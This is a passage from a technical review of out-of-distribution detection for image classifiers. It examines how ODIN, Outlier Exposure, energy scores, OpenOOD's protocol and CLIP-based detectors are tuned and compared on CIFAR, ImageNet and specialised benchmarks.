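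The claim of "irreducible" error is also slightly too strong. To estimate the best possible result for a given network, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on its features for both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images, and called this classifier an oracle. Even with DINOv2, a very large model pretrained on internet images, the oracle's AUROC against ImageNet-OOD, a set of new object classes, was more than 5 points below perfect. But Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are not linear, so the oracle's result is not a strict upper limit on theirs.

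Their preferred remedy is to estimate directly the probability that an image comes from another distribution, which requires assuming something about what the outliers look like. They tested the most obvious version by training a ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for "anything else" made of cups and skyscrapers. The network recognised bottles and cans as outliers, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to anything in the extra class.

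## Tuning and training on outlier images

Researchers can use outlier images before testing, either to choose a method's settings or to train the network. Even if none of these images are reused in the test, the result may be too optimistic when both sets come from the same source, because someone who deploys a classifier usually has no sample of the outliers it will receive.

### How ODIN got its settings

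ODIN has two settings, the temperature $T$ and the size $\varepsilon$ of the change to the pixels. Liang and colleagues considered ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 evenly spaced values of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.004, for 210 combinations. They held out 1,000 random images from each outlier set and chose the combination that accepted the fewest of them when the threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR images. They then tested this combination on the remaining outliers. Two of the $\varepsilon$ values they list for a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet, 0.0005 and 0.0011, are not on this grid, so they must have searched more finely in places.

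On LSUN-Resize, a CIFAR-10 DenseNet accepted 33.6% of the outliers with MSP and 3.8% with ODIN. The 1,000 images used to tune ODIN were not in the test, so the improvement can't come from fitting particular test images. But they came from the same collection of scenes as the test images and were shrunk with the same software. The 3.8% therefore applies to a user who already has 1,000 examples of the kind of outlier the detector will face. Such a user could also train an ordinary two-class network to recognise those outliers.

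Zhang and colleagues count this among the field's "erroneous practices" and cite ODIN as an example. Liang and colleagues had already answered the objection in an appendix, where they chose the settings on one outlier set and tested them on the others. The table gives the percentage of outliers that their CIFAR-10 networks accepted.

| Network | Test outliers | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the same set | ODIN, tuned on the other LSUN set | ODIN, tuned on Gaussian noise |
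|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | LSUN-Resize | 33.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet | LSUN-Crop | 39.3 | 8.1 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN-Resize | 35.0 | 17.6 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| Wide ResNet | LSUN-Crop | 35.0 | 21.8 | 28.2 | 29.7 |

The appendix differs slightly from the main results for the DenseNet, with 4.8% instead of 3.8% on LSUN-Resize and 8.1% instead of 8.7% on LSUN-Crop.

For the DenseNet, six of the seven tuning sets led to the same settings, $T = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, while tuning on LSUN-Crop led to leaving the pixels unchanged. The six included both kinds of noise, so a researcher with no outlier photographs could have reached the same result on LSUN-Resize. Tuning on the test source helped more on LSUN-Crop, but even with settings tuned on noise, ODIN accepted far fewer of those images than MSP did. The appendix therefore supports Liang and colleagues'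 claim that the choice of tuning set matters little, at least for this network and these outliers.

Their answer is weaker for other cases, because they exchanged tuning sets only for networks trained on CIFAR-10, and the best settings varied more on CIFAR-100. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the best $\varepsilon$ ranged from 0.0018 for LSUN-Resize to 0.0038 for LSUN-Crop. The best temperature was 1000 for all five sets of natural images but 1 for both kinds of noise, so noise would have been a poor choice for tuning.

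Near-OOD images may need different settings again. When Liang and colleagues tested the DenseNet on held-out CIFAR-100 classes, the best combination was $T = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, which is almost the same as plain MSP. The appendix includes no test of whether settings chosen on scenes or noise would work for such outliers.

### ODIN's result in OpenOOD

OpenOOD tunes settings on separate validation outliers, and under this procedure ODIN does worse than MSP on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues report an average far-OOD AUROC of 87.96% for ODIN and 90.73% for MSP. ODIN's earlier lead may have come from tuning on the test sources, but the two papers differ in many other ways that could also explain the change.

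Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a smoothly falling learning rate, while the DenseNet in the ODIN paper trained for 300 epochs with two abrupt drops in learning rate. The ODIN paper also used none of OpenOOD's four far-OOD sets for CIFAR networks. When tuning, OpenOOD picks the settings with the best AUROC, whereas the ODIN paper picked those with the lowest FPR95.

The next table compares AUROC (%) across three papers. The two rows from Liu and colleagues are averages recalculated from their results for each set.

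| Source | Network | Outliers | MSP | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | DenseNet | LSUN-Resize | 95.4 | 99.2 |
| Liang and colleagues | Wide ResNet | LSUN-Resize | 93.9 | 95.4 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wide ResNet | LSUN-Crop, LSUN-Resize, iSUN | 92.3 | 95.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | Wide ResNet | Textures, SVHN, Places365 | 89.5 | 87.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18 | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

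On a single Wide ResNet, ODIN scored 2.8 points higher than MSP on three sets from the ODIN paper and 2.4 points lower on three sets from OpenOOD. OpenOOD reports a deficit of 2.8 points for ODIN, so the change of outlier sets could account for most of the reversal. The network also matters, since with the same tuning procedure ODIN gained 3.8 points on LSUN-Resize with the DenseNet but only 1.5 with the Wide ResNet.

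OpenOOD's near-OOD results also make tuning unlikely to be the main cause. The validation outliers are Tiny ImageNet images, so settings tuned on them should suit the near-OOD group, which includes other Tiny ImageNet images. Yet ODIN trails MSP by more there, with an AUROC of 82.9% against 88.0%. Measuring the effect of tuning alone would require running ODIN twice on the same networks and test images, once with each way of choosing the settings.

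### Training with Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure uses outliers more directly, by training the network to make low-confidence predictions on them. For CIFAR, Hendrycks and colleagues took training outliers from the web collection 80 Million Tiny Images, after removing the CIFAR images. Fine-tuning used only about 1% of the collection, and a fixed set of 50,000 images worked almost as well.

They also needed outliers for choosing the weight of the extra loss term. For this they used uniform noise and altered versions of the in-distribution images, which are easy to make without knowing anything about the test outliers:

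- the average of two images, both arithmetic and geometric;
- an image cut into 16 squares and put back together in the wrong order;
- an image with speckle noise, inverted colours, or shifted and reordered colour channels.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose one weight for all their image experiments. This procedure is stricter than ODIN's, and they warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of methods tuned for each outlier set.

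With outliers as the positive class, Outlier Exposure lowered the average FPR95 of CIFAR-10 networks across eight outlier sets from 34.9% to 9.5%. Among those sets, FPR95 fell from 28.8% to 4.8% on SVHN and from 43.5% to 28.0% on CIFAR-100. Training with the outliers from the start lowered the average further, to 6.2%, and gave a lower classification error, but it takes longer than fine-tuning.

The choice of training outliers had a large effect. When Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images with added noise as outliers, the network memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything else. They also tested a method that trains a second network to generate artificial outliers. This method raised the average FPR95 from 32.3% to 37.3%, while further training on real images lowered it to 11.8%.

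The variety of the outlier images mattered as well as their realism. A CIFAR-10 network had an average AUPR of 78.5% with ten CIFAR-100 classes as training outliers, 85.1% with 30 classes and 85.3% with 50. Using the ten CIFAR-10 classes as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network.

### Did the network train on the test classes?

Removing the CIFAR images from the training outliers did not remove their classes. The collection of 80 million pictures that CIFAR-100 was drawn from almost certainly contains other images of its classes, such as bottles and beds. A CIFAR-10 network tested with CIFAR-100 as the outlier set may therefore have already been trained on outliers showing the same kinds of object. The training outliers probably also included some dogs and trucks, which are CIFAR-10 classes, and training the network to treat them as outliers could make detection worse.

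Of the five natural outlier sets, CIFAR-100 benefited least, though it should have benefited most if shared classes were the main source of the gains. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a case with little obvious overlap. They trained a network to read the digits in SVHN and exposed it to the same web photographs, and its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. The training can carry over to quite different images, but the size of the gain on CIFAR still depends on how well the training outliers cover the test sets.

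### Energy fine-tuning on the same images

Liu and colleagues compared their energy loss with Outlier Exposure under nearly equal conditions. With each method, they fine-tuned a Wide ResNet for ten epochs, using the same auxiliary images, learning rate and batch sizes. They also tried 12 combinations of the energy loss's two margins on the validation outliers from the Outlier Exposure paper. The table gives the percentage of outliers accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR images.

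| Outliers | CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-10, energy fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, Outlier Exposure | CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 12.94 | 5.34 | 61.11 | 57.01 |
| SVHN | 4.36 | 1.04 | 65.91 | 28.97 |
| Places365 | 19.07 | 9.00 | 57.92 | 51.23 |
| LSUN-Crop | 2.89 | 1.67 | 21.92 | 16.04 |
| LSUN-Resize | 5.59 | 1.25 | 69.36 | 64.83 |
| iSUN | 6.32 | 1.60 | 72.39 | 67.23 |
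| Average | 8.53 | 3.32 | 58.10 | 47.55 |

Energy fine-tuning accepted fewer outliers than Outlier Exposure in all 12 comparisons. On CIFAR-10 the average share of outliers accepted fell from 8.53% to 3.32%, though the average AUROC rose by only 0.6 points because both methods were already above 98%. On CIFAR-100 the gap in outliers accepted is 10.6 points, but half of it comes from SVHN. Without SVHN, the averages are 56.5% for Outlier Exposure and 51.3% for energy fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each network only once, so a second run might change the smaller differences.

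Outlier Exposure averages 8.53% on CIFAR-10 here and 9.5% in the original paper, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the papers used different outlier sets and opposite conventions for FPR95.

### The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images

In mid-2020 MIT withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images after researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found racist and sexist slurs among its labels, along with offensive pictures. The dataset's creators had copied the labels automatically from WordNet, a database of English words. They decided not to clean the dataset because it had too many images to check by hand and people could not reliably recognise offensive content at 32×32 pixels. They asked other researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

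The withdrawal came two years after Outlier Exposure appeared and in the same year as the energy paper. Nobody can now repeat those experiments exactly with an official copy of the data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 remained in use, although their images came from the same collection.

No single dataset replaced 80 Million Tiny Images after its withdrawal. Some researchers use 300K Random Images, a cleaned subset of it, and others use downscaled ImageNet photographs. The smaller size should do little harm, since 50,000 images worked well for Hendrycks and colleagues. The change in content could matter more, so results from before and after the withdrawal may differ even for the same method.

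### Separate classes for training, validation and testing

OpenOOD now requires training, validation and test outliers to have different classes. In the first version, some training outliers belonged to the same classes as test outliers, and Zhang and colleagues say this turned the task into ordinary supervised classification without anyone noticing. For example, a network trained on pictures of lizards labelled "unfamiliar" only has to recognise lizards in the test.

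For each post-hoc method, version 1.5 tries a range of settings and keeps the one that best separates held-out CIFAR images from 1,000 Tiny ImageNet validation images. The Tiny ImageNet images come from 20 classes that the test leaves out. Version 1.5 then uses the chosen setting on all six test sets. Researchers who train a network can use the same images to decide which checkpoint to keep.

For training, Zhang and colleagues built a set called TIN-597. They started with the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that are not in Tiny ImageNet and used WordNet to remove the 203 that were related to classes in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. This keeps familiar objects out of the training outliers.

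Tiny ImageNet and TIN-597 contain different classes, but both come from ImageNet, so their photographs have similar sources and styles. Zhang and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure with TIN-597 raised the near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 to 88.3%, from 80.3% for MSP on an ordinarily trained network. They attribute this gain to the similarity between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet, which is half of the near-OOD group. The far-OOD gain was smaller, from 77.8% to 81.4%.

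A single test set could account for almost all of that near-OOD gain. With the old training outliers, Hendrycks and colleagues got an AUROC of only 75.7% for a CIFAR-100 network detecting CIFAR-10 images. If training with TIN-597 gave a similar figure, say 77%, then the AUROC on Tiny ImageNet must have been 99.6% for the two to average 88.3%. Such uneven results would not mean that the network had become good at detecting unfamiliar objects in general.

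The validation images have the same weakness on a smaller scale, since they come from a dataset that is also used for testing. Validation outliers from an unrelated source would be stricter.

### Why outlier training needs its own table

Liu and colleagues compare six methods in one table. By average FPR95 on CIFAR-10, MSP on the ordinary network ranks last, at 51.0%, while Outlier Exposure, which also uses MSP, ranks second, at 8.5%. The difference comes from the extra training, so the ranking doesn't measure how good a score MSP is. A reader who overlooked which networks had trained on outliers would compare the energy score's 33.0% on the ordinary network with Outlier Exposure's 8.5% and think the energy score much worse than MSP.

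Training on outliers does not guarantee a better result. On CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis score accepted 54.0% of outliers without such training, while Outlier Exposure, which trains on outliers, accepted 58.1%. In OpenOOD, MCD trains on TIN-597 but has a near-OOD AUROC of 77.1% on CIFAR-100, about three points below MSP. Another method that trains on outliers, UDG, lowers the network's classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 71.5%. Results tables that include such methods need a column for classification accuracy, which post-hoc scores leave unchanged.

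Zhang and colleagues sort methods into three groups (post-hoc methods, methods that train without outliers, and methods that train with them) and mark the best result in each. Methods trained with outliers can be compared only if they use the same auxiliary images, as in the energy paper. A table of post-hoc scores should likewise state which images the researchers used to choose each method's settings.

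### Tuning without outlier images

Some recent work tries to do without validation outliers. Most networks average each feature over the area of the image before the final layer. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, argue that this discards useful information. One version of their method adds back some of the variation within the image:

$$h(x) = \mu(x) + \gamma\,\sigma(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a feature over the image, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\gamma$ is a setting. They report choosing their settings without a held-out set of outliers. Another version uses the maximum of each feature in place of the average, so it has no $\gamma$ to choose.

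Test outliers can still influence such a comparison. *DAVIS* needs an existing score, such as energy or nearest neighbours, to turn its new features into a decision. For ImageNet, Hassan and colleagues report the best combination of *DAVIS* and a score in their main results. If they chose that combination by its test results, they used the test outliers to select the score. They also tuned the other methods in their tables with each method's official procedure, which may rely on outliers. A fair comparison would give every method the same information.

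Even researchers who never look at an outlier image make an assumption about outliers when they choose a method that reshapes a network's features before scoring them. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) assume a distribution of outliers, derive the best way to reshape features for it, and find that different assumptions lead to different methods. For example, capping large feature values suits noisy outliers, while removing small values suits outliers whose features have a wider spread of extremes.

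Mondal and colleagues state their assumptions and use them to design a new way of reshaping the features. They compared it with the post-hoc methods in OpenOOD and report that it was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three for every dataset and network they tested.

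## How methods compare under a common protocol and with pretrained models

OpenOOD tests all post-hoc scores on the same trained networks and the same outlier images, so no method can look better just because it was tested on a better network. Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 networks on each CIFAR dataset for 100 epochs. The networks classify 95.1% of CIFAR-10 test images and 77.3% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Each detection test uses 9,000 in-distribution images.

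### OpenOOD's results

The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over three training runs for CIFAR. The ImageNet-1K results come from a single ResNet-50 and use different outlier sets. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy score, while ASH removes the smaller values and adjusts the rest. LogitNorm divides the logit vector by its length during training, so the network cannot lower its loss just by scaling up all its logits.

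| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.03 ± 0.25 | 90.73 ± 0.43 | 77.76 ± 0.44 | 85.23 |
| Energy | 87.58 ± 0.46 | 91.21 ± 0.92 | 79.77 ± 0.61 | 89.47 |
| ODIN | 82.87 ± 1.85 | 87.96 ± 0.61 | 79.28 ± 0.21 | 89.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 ± 2.40 | 89.72 ± 1.36 | 69.39 ± 1.39 | 74.25 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 ± 0.20 | 92.96 ± 0.14 | 82.40 ± 0.17 | 90.18 |
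| ReAct | 87.11 ± 0.61 | 90.42 ± 1.41 | 80.39 ± 0.49 | 93.67 |
| ASH | 75.27 ± 1.04 | 78.49 ± 2.58 | 80.58 ± 0.66 | 95.74 |
| LogitNorm | 92.33 ± 0.08 | 96.74 ± 0.06 | 81.53 ± 1.26 | 91.54 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 ± 0.21 | 96.00 ± 0.13 | 81.41 ± 1.49 | not tested |

On CIFAR-10, energy's half-point lead over MSP on far-OOD images turns into a half-point deficit on near-OOD images. If results vary normally between runs, a 95% confidence interval for the mean $\bar{r}$ of three runs with standard deviation $s$ is

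$$\bar{r} \pm 4.30\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{3}}.$$

For far-OOD images, the intervals are ±2.3 points for energy and ±1.1 for MSP, so there is no good reason to prefer either score based on these AUROCs. Nearest neighbours has an interval of only ±0.35, and its 2.2-point lead over MSP is much more convincing.

LogitNorm and Outlier Exposure, which both change how the network is trained, do best on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours, applied to a normally trained network, does slightly better than either at detecting far-OOD images.

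Most post-hoc scores get similar near-OOD results on CIFAR-100. MSP, the baseline from 2016, has an AUROC of 80.27%, energy 80.91% and the maximum logit 81.05%. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists 80.18% for nearest neighbours and 81.31% for GEN. GEN, which measures how evenly the classifier spreads its probability, is the best of these but only one point ahead of MSP. Mahalanobis is far behind at 58.69%, while Outlier Exposure, which trains on outliers similar to the test ones, reaches 88.30%.

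### Differences that a shared protocol leaves

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, ran 23 post-hoc methods on the CIFAR networks that OpenOOD released. For CIFAR-10, their MSP results average 90.70% AUROC over the four far-OOD sets, very close to OpenOOD's 90.73%.

Krumpl and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 52.9% for MSP on the same four sets, whereas OpenOOD's average is 31.7%. The difference probably comes from the choice of positive class, since Krumpl and colleagues describe a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images and OpenOOD uses one that catches 95% of outliers. This choice also reverses the ranking of GEN and MSP, with GEN worse in OpenOOD (34.7% against 31.7%) but much better in the newer paper (40.6% against 52.9%).

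With the threshold set on ID images, energy also does clearly better than MSP on CIFAR-10. It accepts fewer outliers from each of the six sets, and an average of 38.3% of far outliers. This matches the original energy paper, where FPR95 improved much more than AUROC. On CIFAR-100 the advantage disappears, and both scores accept about 81% of far outliers.

Some AUROCs differ between papers by more than the metric convention can explain. For the Gram matrices method on CIFAR-10, OpenOOD reports 58.7% on near-OOD and 71.7% on far-OOD images, while the results of Krumpl and colleagues average 83.7% and 93.8%. The networks and outlier sets are the same, so the implementations or their settings must differ. In the newer paper, the method is slightly better than nearest neighbours on far-OOD images, whereas a reader using OpenOOD's table would dismiss it.

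Settings may also explain a smaller difference for SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for its predicted class. Its far-OOD AUROC is 85.3% in OpenOOD and 91.6% in the newer paper, where the search for settings included three similarity measures.

### How much the network matters

Changing the type of network does not always change an average much. In the energy paper, MSP had an average FPR95 of 51.04% on six outlier sets with a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Sun and Li (2022), who introduced the post-hoc method DICE, report 48.73% for MSP on the same six sets with a DenseNet. This 2.3-point gap is far smaller than the 17 points that Hendrycks and colleagues found between two Wide ResNets of the same size trained with different code. Comparable results therefore need matching training procedures as well as matching architectures.

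Results also vary more between training runs for some methods than for others. OpenGAN, which trains a second network as the detector, has a far-OOD AUROC of 54.6% on CIFAR-10 in Zhang and colleagues' table, with a standard deviation of 15.5 points. A single run could therefore score well above or below the 50% expected from guessing.

### From CIFAR to ImageNet

A method's results on CIFAR-10 can be a poor guide to its performance on other datasets. ASH's far-OOD AUROC is 12 points below MSP's on CIFAR-10 but 10.5 points above it on ImageNet-1K, where ASH is the best post-hoc method in OpenOOD's table. For near-OOD images, nearest neighbours is the best post-hoc method on CIFAR-10, but its AUROC on ImageNet-1K is 71.1%, below MSP's 76.0%.

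Across the post-hoc methods, AUROC rankings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K are only weakly correlated. The rank correlation is about 0.3 for near-OOD images and 0.2 for far-OOD images, where 1 would mean the same order on both datasets and 0 would mean no relation. With fewer than 20 methods, correlations this low could easily arise by chance.

ASH also beats MSP with a smaller network, so the larger ResNet-50 used for ImageNet-1K is not the main reason for its improvement. For ImageNet-200, OpenOOD's 200-class subset, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, as they did for CIFAR. ASH has a far-OOD AUROC of 93.9% there, compared with 90.1% for MSP. It also beats MSP on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100, so CIFAR-10 is the only one of OpenOOD's four training sets where it does not.

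ASH's success on ImageNet is also fragile. The next table compares far-OOD AUROC for two ResNet-50 networks with different published weights. The right column averages the separate results of Krumpl and colleagues for the three outlier sets.

| Method | Weights used by Zhang and colleagues | Weights used by Krumpl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.2 | 81.5 |
| Energy | 89.5 | 51.4 |
| ASH | 95.7 | 30.0 or 75.8, depending on the version |
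| Nearest neighbours | 90.2 | 88.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 74.3 | 93.7 |

ASH is best and Mahalanobis worst with the first network. With the second, Mahalanobis is best and one version of ASH does far worse than guessing. ASH also fails on transformers, a different family of networks. Yahiaoui and colleagues list its far-OOD AUROCs on two transformers as 51.6% and 44.6%.

Researchers therefore cannot fix the problem simply by moving from CIFAR to ImageNet. They would also need to test several networks, including some with the same architecture but different training.

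### Recent results without large-scale pretraining

OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) is a public leaderboard with separate tables for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and researchers are invited to submit new methods. In later papers, researchers can reuse its results for older methods and run a new post-hoc score on the same released networks.

In March 2026, Yahiaoui and colleagues proposed BBAS, a score based on the ranges of a network's features. The method divides the training images of each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of every feature in each cluster, and these ranges form a box. Depending on the version, a test image's score gets worse as more of its features fall outside the nearest box or as they fall further outside it. Another version averages the scores for all classes, weighted by the classifier's probabilities.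 It reaches 90.8% on near-OOD and 95.1% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10.

The far-OOD result is two points above that of nearest neighbours, but the near-OOD result is only 0.1 points higher. An experiment on CIFAR-100 suggests why the gains differ. Using only the features just before the logits, BBAS had an AUROC of 83.5% on far-OOD images and 79.6% on near-OOD images. When Yahiaoui and colleagues added features from earlier layers, the far-OOD result rose to 90.0% and the near-OOD result fell to 77.1%. Earlier layers respond to edges and textures, which help to recognise a house number but are similar in photographs of familiar and unfamiliar objects.

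PRISM, which Krumpl and colleagues proposed in September 2026, also combines layers. It joins features from four depths of the network and finds the directions in which they vary most across the training images. Its score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class along those directions, multiplied by the squared length of the part of the features that those directions do not capture.

PRISM's published averages are 94.50% on CIFAR-10 and 86.62% on CIFAR-100, but they cannot be compared with OpenOOD's. Krumpl and colleagues added a third group of "extreme" outliers (microscope images of tissue and photographs of industrial goods) and gave it the same weight as the near and far groups. PRISM detects these extreme outliers almost perfectly. On OpenOOD's own groups, it averages 88.5% on CIFAR-100 for far-OOD images and 74.1% for near-OOD images, which is six points below MSP's near-OOD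 average.

Extreme outliers can be hard for some scores to detect. An image can be very unlike the training data and still produce large logits. For a CIFAR-10 network, the energy score has an AUROC of 78.4% on the industrial photographs, compared with 86.2% on CIFAR-100 images.

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, published in June 2026, uses the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply it bends as the network's weights change. The paper reports higher curvature for outliers than for ID images. On CIFAR-100, the total curvature is about 10,600 for ID images, 25,400 for near-OOD images and 26,000 for far-OOD images. The small difference between near and far outliers fits the CIFAR-100 AUROCs above, where far outliers are not consistently easier to detect.

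Changing how the network is trained still gives better results on CIFAR-10 than these post-hoc scores. One combined method trains the network to predict how far an image has been rotated and blends the training images with artificial pictures such as fractals. Its AUROC is 94.86% on near-OOD images, about level with Outlier Exposure, and 98.18% on far-OOD images, two points higher than Outlier Exposure.

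### Pretrained models

Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan used pretraining to improve detection in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). They took a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as outliers, the AUROC exceeded 96%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier method.

Many later studies use CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP gives an image and a matching text similar features, so it can classify CIFAR-10 images by comparing them with the ten class names. The simplest CLIP-based detector, MCM, turns these similarities into probabilities and uses the highest one as its score, much like MSP.

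Another method, NegLabel, also compares the image with "negative" words, which are unlike any of the class names. If $s_i(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and text $i$, the score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{classes}} e^{s_i(x)/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negatives}} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature. A picture of a bottle should be more similar to some of the negative words than to "cat" or "truck", which lowers its score.

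*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes how the negative words are chosen. Its method, InterNeg, averages the CLIP features of 16 training images from each class. It keeps a word only if it is further from each class's average than the class's own name is. For CIFAR, it uses 70,000 such words. During testing, it also turns images that look clearly unfamiliar into additional negatives.

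The table compares AUROC on OpenOOD's groups. AdaNeg is an earlier CLIP method that also adapts at test time. The PRISM row is recalculated from the results for each outlier set.

| Method | Large-scale pretraining | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 88.03 | 90.73 | 80.27 | 77.76 |
| BBAS, weighted by class | none | 90.76 | 95.08 | 80.26 | 87.55 |
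| PRISM | none | 89.16 | 95.13 | 74.12 | 88.51 |
| MCM | CLIP | 91.92 | 95.54 | 71.00 | 76.00 |
| NegLabel | CLIP | 94.58 | 98.39 | 70.58 | 89.68 |
| AdaNeg | CLIP | 94.78 | 99.26 | 84.60 | 95.25 |
| InterNeg | CLIP | 95.13 | 99.29 | 85.45 | 96.39 |

InterNeg has the best AUROC in every column. MCM and NegLabel also use pretrained models, but on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 they do worse than MSP on a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 was trained on 500 labelled images per class, while MCM and NegLabel had only the class names. On CIFAR-10, InterNeg's near-OOD AUROC is only 0.3 points higher than that of the network trained with rotations and artificial images.

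Much of InterNeg's improvement comes from adapting to the test images. In an experiment with ImageNet-1K, its way of choosing words lowered the share of accepted outliers only from 25.4% to 24.1%. Adding negatives during the test, without the new word choice, lowered it to 14.8%. With these added negatives, an image's score depends on the images tested before it, and a stream of MNIST digits gives the detector examples of the outliers it has to find. MSP and nearest neighbours have a harder task because they score each image separately.

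Xu and colleagues set the FPR95 threshold on ID images. The next table gives the percentage of outliers accepted by InterNeg and by nearest neighbours on a ResNet-18. The nearest-neighbour results come from Krumpl and colleagues.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-10, InterNeg | CIFAR-100, nearest neighbours | CIFAR-100, InterNeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other CIFAR dataset | 50.85 | 37.26 | 80.88 | 60.10 |
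| Tiny ImageNet | 45.46 | 10.60 | 73.83 | 64.99 |
| MNIST | 34.84 | 0.00 | 83.34 | 0.01 |
| SVHN | 47.90 | 0.06 | 70.15 | 3.23 |
| Textures | 40.74 | 0.41 | 74.57 | 21.16 |
| Places365 | 42.77 | 9.89 | 78.31 | 55.68 |

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, InterNeg detects MNIST perfectly but misclassifies 37% of CIFAR-100 images as ID. Its near-OOD average is lower, at 23.9%, because it makes far fewer errors on Tiny ImageNet. Sharpness may partly explain this difference. Tiny ImageNet images start out larger than CIFAR images, so they could look sharper when enlarged for CLIP, and CLIP may be responding to that as well as to content.

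With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-10 as outliers, InterNeg's AUROC is 84.2%, well below what Fort and colleagues reported for the same pair in 2021. They had further trained their model on all of CIFAR-100, so the gap reflects the value of that training more than progress since then. CLIP also dates from 2021, and newer pretrained models could exceed its results.

### Has the model already seen the outliers?

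CLIP's training data almost certainly included captioned pictures of digits, bottles and beds, so these are outliers only because they are not CIFAR-10 classes. The negative words come from WordNet and may even include the names of the outlier classes, since most CIFAR-100 classes are common nouns. A detector that matches a photograph of a bottle with the word "bottle" has recognised a familiar object.

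The same concern applies to pretraining on ImageNet-21k, whose classes include animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Fort and colleagues' network had therefore probably learned from labelled pictures of the kinds of objects it was later tested on as outliers.

Xu and colleagues call their method "zero-shot" because it doesn't train CLIP further, and they point out that users normally have a few images of the classes they care about. That is true in many practical uses, and a user who wants to keep bottles out of a collection of animal photographs has no reason to avoid using what CLIP has learned about bottles. But the result can't be used to judge how a classifier would react to something truly new, which the benchmark was originally meant to test.

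Zhang and colleagues made a more controlled comparison on ImageNet-1K, using transformers of the same size trained in three ways. CLIP was clearly better than the ordinarily trained network on far-OOD images, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images and then had a simple classifier added, was better in every test. Its advantage cannot come from exposure to the outliers' names, although its training images may have included similar objects.

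### CIFAR against larger and specialised benchmarks

Specialised images are a harder test for models pretrained on the web, because the web has fewer captioned examples of them. OpenMIBOOD has three medical tasks, which use microscope images of tissue, video from inside the body and brain scans. ICONIC-444 contains photographs from industrial sorting, with tasks such as recognising defects in almonds or wheat. Krumpl and colleagues tested post-hoc methods on both. The table gives their average AUROCs, which include the extreme outliers.

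| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | OpenMIBOOD | ICONIC-444 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.97 | 78.55 | 77.94 | 57.82 | 73.06 |
| Energy | 87.49 | 81.01 | 41.68 | 55.10 | 67.26 |
| Nearest neighbours | 91.49 | 80.87 | 85.64 | 75.52 | 92.47 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.66 | 63.83 | 89.83 | 83.51 | 95.31 |
| PRISM | 94.50 | 86.62 | 89.96 | 94.86 | 96.56 |

MSP and energy perform fairly well on CIFAR but poorly on the medical images. On the wheat task in ICONIC-444, energy's AUROC is 26%, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. Mahalanobis is the weakest method in the table on CIFAR-100 but the second best on both specialised benchmarks. Someone using CIFAR-100 results to choose a detector for a factory would probably reject Mahalanobis.

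This reversal may come partly from how the benchmarks define an outlier. In the microscope task, the near-OOD images differ from the training images in their source, such as the scanner, so a detector should respond to image appearance. OpenOOD defines outliers by class, which makes the same sensitivity a weakness.

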